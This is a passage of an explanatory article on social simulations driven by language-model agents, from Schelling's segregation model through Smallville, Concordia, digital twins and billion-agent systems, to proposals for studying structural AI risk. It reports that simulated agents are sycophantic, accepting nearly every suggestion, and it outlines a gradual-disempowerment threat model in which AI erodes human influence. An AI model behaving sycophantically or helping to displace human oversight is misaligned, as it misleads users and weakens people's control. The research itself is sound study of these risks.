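# Language-model agent simulations of society and what they can show about structural AI risk

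## How language models entered social simulation

A social simulation is a computer model of a group, such as a town, a market or a set of states, which researchers run to see how the group changes over time. Since 2023 researchers have built social simulations in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, determine what the members do and say. Social scientists hope to test theories and policies in them before trying anything on real people. Some AI safety researchers want to use them to study harms that no test of a single AI system would reveal, because the harms come from the way many AI systems, people and institutions affect one another. Researchers disagree about how much such a simulation can show about a real society. Part of that disagreement predates language models and comes from agent-based modelling, the method the new simulations build on.

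### Agent-based models

An agent-based model, usually run on a computer, has many individual agents follow rules and interact so that researchers can observe the patterns that form in the group. The economist Thomas Schelling built one of the earliest, which needed no computer, to study how far people's separate choices about where to live could segregate a neighbourhood when no law or organisation required it. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), he placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line, with each symbol standing for a person. A person was content if at least four of their eight nearest neighbours were of the same kind as them. Anyone who wasn't content moved to the nearest point on the line that met this condition.

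At the start, 26 of the 70 were discontented. Their moves made some of the others discontented, and those moved too. After two rounds everyone was content, and the line had sorted into six solid blocks of about twelve, with 81.5% of neighbours of the same kind. This sorting wasn't necessary, since a line that alternated stars and zeros would also have given everyone the required half.

Schelling got the same effect with two kinds of pieces, zeros and stars, on a board of 208 squares, which anyone can repeat with pennies and nickels. In the random starting position, on average 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours were stars. Once every piece with too few neighbours of its own kind had moved, the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths. The proportion of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind rose from about 10% to about 40%. Segregation was slight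 when the rule required about a third of a piece's neighbours to be of its own kind, and striking when it required half.

In another run, Schelling changed the pieces' preference so that each needed three neighbours of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares and was indifferent to the other kind. The board came out nearly as segregated as before. Someone who saw only the two finished boards could not have told which preference produced which, and Schelling concluded that group patterns usually do not reveal individual motives.

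In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, a much richer model that runs on a computer. Its agents roam a grid in search of sugar, following local rules for movement, reproduction, trade, combat and the spread of culture and disease. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) describes an experiment on inheritance. Agents get their eyesight from one parent or the other, and those who see further find more sugar, so average eyesight improves over the generations. When Epstein and Axtell reran the model with a rule that lets agents leave their sugar to their children, average eyesight came out lower than in the first run, because the children of rich agents survived even if they saw badly. Much of the method's appeal is that researchers can rerun a simulated society with a single custom changed, which they can't do with a real one.

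Epstein also gave the field its motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, a researcher who wants to explain a pattern such as segregation has to show that agents following plausible rules could produce it. Epstein also cautioned, though people quote this less often, that a model that grows the pattern is only a candidate explanation, since different rules may produce the same pattern, as they did on Schelling's boards. Researchers then have to study individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory, to find out which rules people follow.

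A model can also fail to reproduce the pattern, and Epstein counted this as a strength of the method. One project simulated households in an Arizona valley where the Anasazi lived from about 800 to 1300, using the real record of rainfall and soil. The simulated population followed the main turning points of the real one, including a crash around 1300, though it was generally too large. Unlike the real population, it never vanished. Epstein took this to mean that food supply alone probably did not drive the Anasazi out, and that institutions or culture played a part.

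Few models could be checked against a record of that quality, and many social scientists stayed sceptical. One complaint was that the agents were crude. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, write that modellers mostly worked at an abstract level, which made their results less useful. Models rarely combined what behavioural economists know about how people decide with what other economists know about how institutions manage shared resources.

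The other difficulty was calibration, which means setting a model's numbers from data. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) notes that modellers typically write the agents' rules and parameters by hand. Schelling's result depends on whether each agent demands that a third or a half of its neighbours be similar to it, and it is hard to say what survey would tell him which to choose. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, suggests that economists stayed away partly because the models do not always give tidy predictions to check against data. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a researcher's online note, calls the model extremely beautiful but adds that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. Schelling had deliberately left organised discrimination and income differences out of the model, and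 had said that they might well matter more.

### The town of 25 characters

Language models offered a way to address the complaint that agents were too crude. Instead of writing a rule for every situation, a modeller could describe a person in ordinary words, a description called a persona, and have the model generate what that person might do. Models can do this because their training text contains a vast amount of human behaviour. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, usually with a persona and some form of memory.

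The best-known early example is Smallville, the small simulated town in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). It has 25 characters, a café, a pharmacy, a college and a park, and it looks like the computer game The Sims. Each character began as a paragraph of description. One describes John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The characters ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which is far weaker than current models.

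A language model by itself keeps no record of a character's past, and the full record of even two days was too long for the model's input. Park and colleagues therefore built a four-part program around the model.

The first is the memory stream, a plain-English list of everything the character has perceived, with entries such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program records when it created each entry and last retrieved it.

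The second is retrieval, which picks the entries that matter at a given moment. It scores every memory in three ways:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The program asks the language model for it when it stores the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
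- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts on similar subjects.

These scores have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them across all the character's memories: the lowest value becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall in between. It then adds the three with equal weight:

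score = recency + importance + relevance

Maria, for example, is a student who has promised to help decorate the café for a Valentine's Day party. Someone might now ask her about the decorations. The table shows the sum worked out for three of her memories. The hours, the relevance values and the importance score of 6 are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled value.

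| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria cleaned her room | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maria agreed to help decorate the café | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Maria asked Klaus to the party | 18 | 0.914 → 0.25 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 1.45 |

The promise to decorate ranks first, although it is the oldest of the three memories. The program adds the top-scoring memories to the model's input until the space runs out, so if there were room for only two, the memory of the cleaned room would be left out. Rescaling gives the freshest memory a full point for recency and the oldest none, even though the raw recency values lie within 0.11 of one another. A memory's score therefore depends on which other memories are in the stream.

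The third part, reflection, draws general conclusions from separate events. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the language model the latest 100 memories and asks what questions they could answer. It then retrieves relevant memories, asks the model for insights with supporting evidence cited, and stores the insights as new memories. Park and colleagues show the difference with Klaus, another student. When asked to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with, Klaus without reflection chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, while Klaus with reflection chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

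Planning, the last part, keeps a character's day coherent. When the researchers asked the model only what Klaus should do at the present moment, Klaus had lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. The program therefore generates an outline of the day in five to eight pieces, then breaks it into hours, and then into steps of five to fifteen minutes. As the character perceives new things, the program uses the model to determine whether the character should continue with the plan or react, and after a reaction it rewrites the rest of the plan. The program stores both reflections and plans in the memory stream so that it can retrieve them later.

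### What the evaluation measured

Park and colleagues tested whether the characters were believable. They let the town run for two game days and then asked the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of others. For each question they collected answers from the full program, from three reduced versions of it, and from a paid online worker who had watched a replay of the character's life and answered in its voice. One hundred people ranked the five answers from most to least believable, and the researchers converted the ranks into ratings like those used in chess.

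The full program scored 29.89. The score fell to 26.88 without access to reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without any memory stream. The online workers scored 22.95, but the difference between them and the version without memory was not statistically significant. Removing the record of observations lowered the score most, by about 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 for reflections and 1.2 for plans. However, the researchers removed the parts in only one order, and another order might have produced different drops.

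The researchers also removed the parts only for the interview. Every version answered from the history of a town that had run with the full program, because separate runs would have diverged too much to compare. The ratings therefore measure how each part affects a character's answers, not how a town without reflection would have developed.

Park and colleagues measured how information and relationships spread across the whole town. They had given one character, Isabella, the idea of holding the party, and another, Sam, the wish to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy, and the researchers traced each case to a particular conversation. The share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Five of the twelve characters who had been told about the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other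 commitments, and four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go.

Some of the behaviour was wrong. Characters walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, apparently because most dormitory bathrooms hold several people. They were also too agreeable, which Park and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. Isabella rarely refused other characters' suggestions for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and these suggestions eventually led her to say she was interested in English literature.

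The paper was written with games and interactive software in mind and compares its characters to Disney's, so believability was a reasonable goal. But a simulation can be believable without accurately predicting what real people do. The judges decided whether an answer suited a fictional person whose life they had watched, and nobody compared the spread of news in Smallville with its spread in a real town.

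### Concordia and the game master

In Smallville, ordinary game software kept the map and moved the characters, and the language model filled in details, such as a coffee machine's change from "off" to "brewing coffee". Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave the language model a much larger role in Concordia, their software library for building generative agent-based models. In these simulations, language models make some or all of the agents' decisions. Concordia also uses a language model to run the simulated world. The idea comes from Dungeons & Dragons, where one player, the game master, tells the others what happens when they try something.

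A Concordia agent generates a statement of what it attempts, in English. It does so by way of three questions that the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen proposed as a description of how people usually act: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The game master takes the attempt and generates an event. In simplified notation,

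event ~ p( · | state of the world, attempted action)

which means that the program draws the event at random from the outcomes to which the language model *p* gives some probability, in view of the situation and the attempt. The game master then works out who noticed the event and sends those agents a description of it.

The experimenter names grounded variables, such as money, votes or the number of fish left in a fishery, and the game master tracks them to keep the story from drifting. If an agent with five coins tries to buy a meal that costs eight, the game master checks the agent's balance, rejects the purchase and tells the agent. Conventional code can do part of this work, so a modeller may plug in an existing model of a market or a chemical process. This flexibility suits questions about rules and institutions. For example, *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House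 Building Skills* (2024) examines simulated worlds under different governing systems and describes Concordia as one way to build them.

The drawback is that the game master is a second place where the language model's assumptions can enter. If a candidate loses a simulated election after a smear campaign, the cause may be the agents' reactions or the game master's assumptions about how such stories usually go.

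Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged the need for validation, which means testing whether a simulation matches its target system (the real population, institution or set of AI systems being studied) well enough for the claim being made. They ranked comparison with how real people behave in the modelled situation as the strongest evidence, provided the data could not have shaped the model, and agreement with existing theory as much weaker. A modeller needs less evidence to decide which pilot study to run than to make a decision with real consequences. In 2023 they saw no consensus on how to interpret such simulations, and the matter is still in dispute.

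### The risks that simulations might help to study

Much AI safety research examines whether a single AI system is honest or would help someone build a weapon. Structural risk arises from how AI systems, people and institutions interact, even if each AI system works as designed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a large-scale, systemic case, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence would weaken as AI took over the work.

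One way AI could weaken citizens' political representation is through taxation. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose ground to firms that replaced them, wages would shrink, and the state would get most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. The government would then have less reason to care whether its citizens are represented, since it would no longer depend on their labour for revenue. The companies that profit could also spend some of their gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

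In this scenario, no AI system malfunctions and no one needs to intend the result, just as Schelling's board became segregated without any rule requiring it. The argument is based on incentives, not measurements. It assumes that AI can replace people across nearly the whole economy, and that neither redistribution nor voting makes up for the loss. Kulveit and colleagues call for research that better describes how very many actors interact on the scale of a civilisation. Simulation is an obvious method to try, because nobody can run the experiment on a real country.

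### What an agent stands for

A simulation of that process would need at least three kinds of agent: citizens, institutions such as firms and ministries, and AI systems. Agent-based modellers have long used agents to represent things other than individual people. The agents in the Anasazi model were households, and those in another model that Epstein cites were seventeen nations choosing sides in the Second World War. Language models make it easy to lose track of what kind of thing an agent represents, because the same program can play a voter, a central bank or an AI assistant if a few sentences in its instructions are changed.

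Each role calls for different evidence. Agents that represent people should be compared with real people in the same situation, both in how they behave and in how much they vary. Agents that represent institutions should be compared with records of what such institutions have done, because an institution's decisions depend on its many members, its procedures and the limits on its powers. Agents that represent AI systems should have tools, instructions and incentives that resemble those of AI systems in actual use. They don't need to resemble humans, since the language model in the simulation may itself be the subject of the study.

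Isabella's habit of saying yes to everything is an error if she is meant to represent a café owner, but it is a finding for someone studying how polite AI assistants behave when they organise events together, at least about one model from 2023. If the same program were playing a licensing authority, nobody could tell whether the habit was an error or a finding without looking up how often real authorities refuse applications.

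## The case that simulated people can stand in for real people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and many of the people researchers want to hear from never reply. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could supply much of the missing data. It defines a social simulation as data that a language model generates and that researchers can check and use as if it came from human subjects. The paper reports that results so far are limited and that few social scientists have adopted the method. It identifies five problems that limit the method and argues that researchers can make progress on all of them.

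Simulated answers vary less than real people's do, which has been called the problem of diversity. Modellers can restore some of the variation by giving the model much more information about each person, such as a long interview.

Anthis and colleagues use "bias" to mean inaccuracy about a particular group, which can differ from social prejudice. Men hold about 90% of executive posts at the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might simulate equal numbers of men and women in these posts, which would make the simulation less accurate. A model that made most American pharmacists men would also be wrong, since 60% are now women. Anthis and colleagues advise modellers to remove only the biases that reduce accuracy. They also warn against describing a person only by age, sex and ethnicity, because these labels can lead the model to produce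 stereotypes.

Sycophancy, or eagerness to please, made Isabella accept so many suggestions for her party in Smallville. GPT-4 also tends to be more trusting than people in economic games, and even more so when instructed to be. One remedy is to ask the model to predict, as an outside expert, how a particular person will respond, instead of telling it to be that person. Developers want less sycophantic assistants anyway, which should help. But sycophancy comes directly from instruction tuning, so it may be harder to fix than the lack of diversity.

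The last two problems, alienness and generalisation, are harder. Alienness is Anthis and colleagues' term for a model giving humanlike answers for reasons unlike a person's. On personality questionnaires, for instance, models have reproduced the broad patterns but failed on individual items. Such a model may fail to generalise when the question changes. Researchers mostly test simulations on famous surveys of Americans, but they would like to use them where nobody has any data. The case that these problems are tractable depends largely on progress that researchers hope to make. They may learn to read a model's internal workings, and training data may come to cover so much human behaviour that few situations fall outside it. In the meantime, Anthis and colleagues call for researchers to test simulations on data the model cannot have seen, registering the predictions in advance alongside those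 of human experts.

For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations only for pilot studies, which help researchers settle a design before they pay human participants, and for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They leave replacing human subjects altogether for later. The hardest use they describe is running experiments that are impossible with humans, such as testing a large government policy, because researchers could check only parts of the simulation against real people. A simulation of how AI might change a society's institutions would be an experiment of this kind.

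In July 2025 Anthis told Stanford's news service that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. The paper had relied on three results from 2024, and researchers have since extended or retested all of them.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a simulated counterpart for each of 1,052 real people. Joon Sung Park, who led the work, also led the earlier Smallville study. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked about the person's life story and views on subjects such as race and policing, and followed up on the answers. To make each agent, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate the person.

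Participants and agents then completed the same tasks. They answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games, in which the human players could win money, and took part in five previously published experiments. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated all the tasks two weeks later. It would be unreasonable to expect an agent to match a person's answers more closely than that person does.

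The study's best-known figure, 85%, comes from the General Social Survey. Agents gave the same answer as their human counterparts to 68.85% of the questions. Participants gave the same answer as they themselves had given two weeks apart to 81.25%. Dividing one by the other gives what the researchers call normalised accuracy:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The agents therefore got about 69% of the answers right, which is 85% of the person's own consistency rate. Random guessing would score 0.33, so a score of 0.85 is closer to chance than it sounds. The table converts the scores into numbers of questions. For the demographic agents, which received only age, gender, race and political ideology, the first two columns are calculated from their score.

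| Who answers | Same answer as the participant | Questions out of 177 | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27% | 48 | 0.33 |
| Agent with demographics only | about 58% | 102 | 0.71 |
| Agent with interview | 69% | 122 | 0.85 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 81% | 144 | 1.00 |

The two-hour interviews helped the agents predict people's answers to about 20 more questions correctly. They also improved predictions of personality, but not of behavior in the economic games, where the interview agents' average error was no lower than that of agents given only demographics.

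In the experiments, the human participants and the agents reproduced the same four of the five published findings. Effect sizes among agents and people had a correlation of 0.98, but this falls to about 0.75 without one experiment whose effect was ten times larger than any of the others. The agents also exaggerated effects; in a study of power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents.

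In 2026 Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a far stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. After they removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions, interview agents matched 69.4% of answers, almost the same as before. Adding the person's other survey answers to the interview raised this by about three percentage points. In the economic games, the agents predicted a person's choice no better than guessing the average for everyone, however much information they had. Even the best-informed agents overstated the experimental effects, typically by a factor of about five.

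The failure in the games matters more for simulated societies than the success on the survey. A survey records what people say about themselves, and so does an interview. The interview transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. The games record what people do with money at stake, and a simulated economy or election depends on that kind of behaviour. Park and two of the co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that. One of the two, Michael Bernstein, also co-wrote the paper by Anthis and colleagues.

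### Predicting the results of experiments

A simulation may be able to predict which of two messages will persuade more people without copying any individual accurately, since errors about individuals may cancel out in the average. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested this on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. All were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers had publicly fixed their plans beforehand. GPT-4 simulated how varied Americans would respond to each version of the material, and Hewitt and colleagues used the difference between versions as the predicted treatment effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85.

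Anthis and colleagues report this result as 91% of the variation in treatment effects, but 0.91 is the correlation after adjusting the 0.85 for random error in the original experiments. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so it is about 83% after the adjustment and 72% before it. Elsewhere they call the 0.91 an adjusted correlation, and they give −9% for an early version of GPT-3, though a squared correlation can't be negative. Ordinary people who forecast the same experiments reached an adjusted correlation of 0.84.

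The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In its most important check, correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, correlations were lower but comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts.

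GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects. In a commentary on the paper, the economist Steve Bickley estimates that the predictions were around twice the real size. The correlation can still be high, because it measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects and ignores their scale. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. A health agency can use such a model to choose which message to try first, but a government deciding whether a programme is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which fits the supporting role that Anthis and colleagues have in mind.

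### Models trained on human behaviour

All of this work used general-purpose assistants, but Anthis and colleagues expected models trained on records of what people do to perform better. The largest attempt to build such a model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to predict each choice. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In this case, it left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of their number.

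The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, plain Llama 0.58, and specialised models from the psychological literature 0.56, where lower is better. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead over Llama when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task, or tested the models on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training data.

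In these tests, Centaur was given a participant's earlier choices and predicted the next one. A simulated participant has to continue from its own choices, so early errors can grow. Binz and colleagues tried this on three tasks and found human-like results. In a gambling task, for example, Centaur scored 54.1 on average, and people scored 52.8. However, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) repeated this kind of test with several tasks and found that Centaur predicts people's behaviour well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from theirs.

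*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on principle that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism of thought and would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. This is a serious defect for a psychologist, but for someone who only wants a stand-in, it matters only if the lack of a mechanism makes the model fail in new situations, which researchers can test. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some encouragement. AI agents designed fifty experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur and developed theories from the results, some of which carried over to ten experiments with real people.

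Other teams have trained models on survey data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On entirely new studies, their best model's answers were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from.

A percentage gain of this kind is hard to interpret without a simple method to compare it with, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) supplies one. Its model runs on a laptop and predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys. Its error is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions held back from training, the error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every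 group answers like its country as a whole. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in its input, had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the specialised model. The language models are ahead, but national averages alone gave most of their accuracy on the held-back questions.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language-model agent that represents one real person, usually based on that person's earlier answers. The hardest test of digital twins so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by 23 researchers who wanted to see whether the method worked in their own fields. They invited Americans who had each already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to luxury goods. GPT-4.1 answered the new studies' questions as each person's twin.

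The team measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also computed the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each of 164 outcomes.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
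| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record hardly changed the accuracy. It improved the correlation, meaning the twins better predicted who would score higher than whom, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and using Centaur as the base model made the results worse.

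Peng and colleagues also found patterns in the twins' errors. The twins' answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they simulated, and they were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. Twins were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. This would matter in any simulation of how the public responds to AI, because the simulated citizens would start out too comfortable with it. In another comparison, twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The most likely explanation is that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment, so success on famous experiments may partly reflect memorization.

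The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, partly a reply, confirmed several of these distortions for agents given only demographic information. When agents had both interviews and survey answers, the typical distortion fell by about half. These agents also resembled their own person more than they resembled a generic answer, matching the person on 73% of items and a simulation given no information about that person on 64%. However, Park and colleagues gave their agents some answers from a general survey and had them predict others from the same survey, while the twins were tested in new studies on new subjects. A person's past answers seem to help most when the new questions are similar, and questions about a society transformed by AI would be very different.

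### From individuals to populations

The simulated people in these tests cannot affect one another. Studying polarisation, rumours or markets requires interaction, and researchers have tried to build larger simulations for this purpose. Cost limits their size because every decision by every agent normally requires a call to a language model.

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents who travel, work, shop and talk in a model city, with about five million interactions among them and with their surroundings. Ordinary software runs the streets and the economy, and the system handles many agents in parallel so that none has to wait for another's reply from the language model. The paper reports four studies. In one, on gun control, agents who talked only with like-minded agents tended to become more extreme, while those who talked with opponents became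 more moderate. Another traced how inflammatory messages spread. In a third, giving every agent a basic income raised spending and eased depression. The last compared the agents' movements during a hurricane with real mobility data from Hurricane Dorian in 2019, and in both cases travel dropped and then recovered. This study has the firmest benchmark of the four, but a far simpler model would also predict that travel drops during a hurricane.

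*OASIS* (2024), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, simulates X and Reddit with up to a million users. To save computation, it activates only some users at each step, based on how active they usually are, and spreads the work of small open models over many graphics processors. When the team replayed real posts, the posts reached roughly the right number of users, but the chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The team also repeated an experiment in which researchers gave comments a random first vote. People tended to correct an unfair downvote, whereas the agents were more inclined to add to it. A platform designer who relied on these agents would therefore expect too much herding.

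*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents Light Society, the largest of these systems. No earlier system had passed about ten million agents. The team had a language model decide many sample encounters between agents, then trained a much smaller neural network to imitate its decisions. This step, called distillation, saves the most computation because the smaller network replaces most calls to the language model. The system also reuses stored answers to repeated queries and processes similar events in batches.

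In the main experiment, each agent agrees, disagrees or is neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth of the agents are influencers, and in every round 1% of the influencers try to sway the agents linked to them. When half the influencers agreed and half were neutral, the population moved towards agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, it moved towards neutral instead of disagreement. On the statement that the Earth is flat, the population moved towards disagreement even though no influencer had initially disagreed.

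To check the small network that stands in for the language model, Guan and colleagues simulated 10,000 connected agents and had it make none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their decisions. Opinion followed similar curves each time. This shows that the small network imitates the language model, but it doesn't test whether the language model imitates people. Repeated runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%, which is expected when averaging over so many agents. The billion agents share 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, so each profile appears about 100,000 times. More copies reduce random noise but don't correct errors in the language model. In the team's own trust games, where one player decides how much money to risk on another, the average amount changed when they switched language models.

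### A simulated social network

A smaller simulation better shows what the method can contribute. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether the familiar faults of social media come from the algorithms that choose what people see. They built a bare platform with 500 simulated users, whose personas came from a survey of American voters. Users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. Their feeds mixed posts from accounts they followed with posts from strangers, and a stranger's post was more likely to appear the more reposts it had. The platform had no system for learning each user's tastes.

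Three patterns appeared anyway. Users mostly followed members of their own party, a small elite collected most of the followers and reposts, and users with stronger partisan views had somewhat more influence. Larooij and Törnberg trace these patterns to a feedback loop in which users repost what provokes them, each repost exposes the post's author to new followers, and the growing network determines what everyone sees next.

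They then tried six remedies, one at a time:

- Showing posts in order of time spread attention far more evenly, but increased the advantage of extreme users.
- Favouring posts that bridge divides weakened the link between partisanship and influence and slightly increased contact between parties, but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.
- Playing down dominant accounts made reposts a little more equal and changed little else.
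- Showing more posts from the other party had almost no effect.
- Hiding follower and repost counts had little effect.
- Hiding users' biographies had little effect either.

This is close to the exploratory use that Anthis and colleagues endorse. Echo chambers formed without personalised algorithms, so the algorithms are not necessary for them, at least among these agents. Schelling's model likewise produced a pattern without the cause that people blame for it. The tests of the six remedies are weaker evidence. Larooij and Törnberg could compare the three patterns with observations of real platforms, but they had no matching real-world trials of the remedies, and a remedy's effect depends on how users react to a feed they have never seen.

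## The case for studying AI agents in simulated societies of their own

A simulated voter or social-media user is useful only if it behaves roughly as a person would, and those built so far often don't. Some AI safety researchers propose simulations that avoid this requirement because the agents in them represent AI systems. Companies already use language-model agents for work such as customer service and research, and these agents increasingly deal with one another. A researcher who puts the same models into a simulated town or market is studying the AI systems of concern themselves.

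### Why test agents together

AI agents could harm a society in two steps. First, people put agents with certain properties into positions such as control of a company's purchasing. Then the agents interact with one another and with everyone else, which changes the society in ways nobody chose. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, has mostly tried to give individual agents good properties. The argument for multi-agent experiments is that researchers should study the interactions too, and that early work could be unusually valuable because so few researchers do this.

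This work matters only if three conditions hold. First, no single AI system rapidly outgrows the others and takes control. If one did, the outcome would depend on that system alone. Second, developers can make individual agents behave roughly as intended. Otherwise, better rules for how agents deal with each other would do little good. Third, capable agents won't solve their coordination problems without help. Two honest lawyers can drag their clients through a ruinous lawsuit, and agents that serve their users faithfully might draw them into similarly damaging conflicts.

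Studying societies of agents may be useful even if one system quickly improves itself far beyond its rivals, because many agents may still compete before then, and their competition could affect what kind of system prevails. Many people in AI safety expect such a takeover and see little point in this research.

Game theory studies conflict and cooperation mathematically, but it leaves out most details of real situations, and some effects may appear only when many agents interact in a detailed setting. Experiments with AI agents can look for these effects and cost less than experiments with people. Researchers can record everything that happens and examine the models' internal workings. Most importantly, researchers can test the very agents they are worried about.

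Researchers could, for example, test whether a society of agents does better when its members can make binding promises or inspect one another's instructions. They could vary the share of malicious users to learn how readily a model should comply with requests. They could also change one trait in a minority of the agents to see whether everyone benefits. Researchers concerned about gradual disempowerment want to run more ambitious simulations, with hundreds of agents or more, to study how ideas spread among AI systems and which ideas survive. They also want to know whether agents can together escape an arrangement that is bad for all of them but that none can leave on its own, such as a forum where every agent floods the others with messages because quieter agents go unheard.

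Such an experiment uses real models, but the researcher chooses their tools, instructions and neighbours. Results from a short run in a small world may not carry over to a large and changing one. Validating the simulation means comparing it with a population of deployed agents.

### What makes a group of agents a society

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should treat societies of AI agents as a subject of their own, separate both from single agents and from simulations of people. They list four properties that a group needs before it counts as a society, and each of them excludes some familiar systems:

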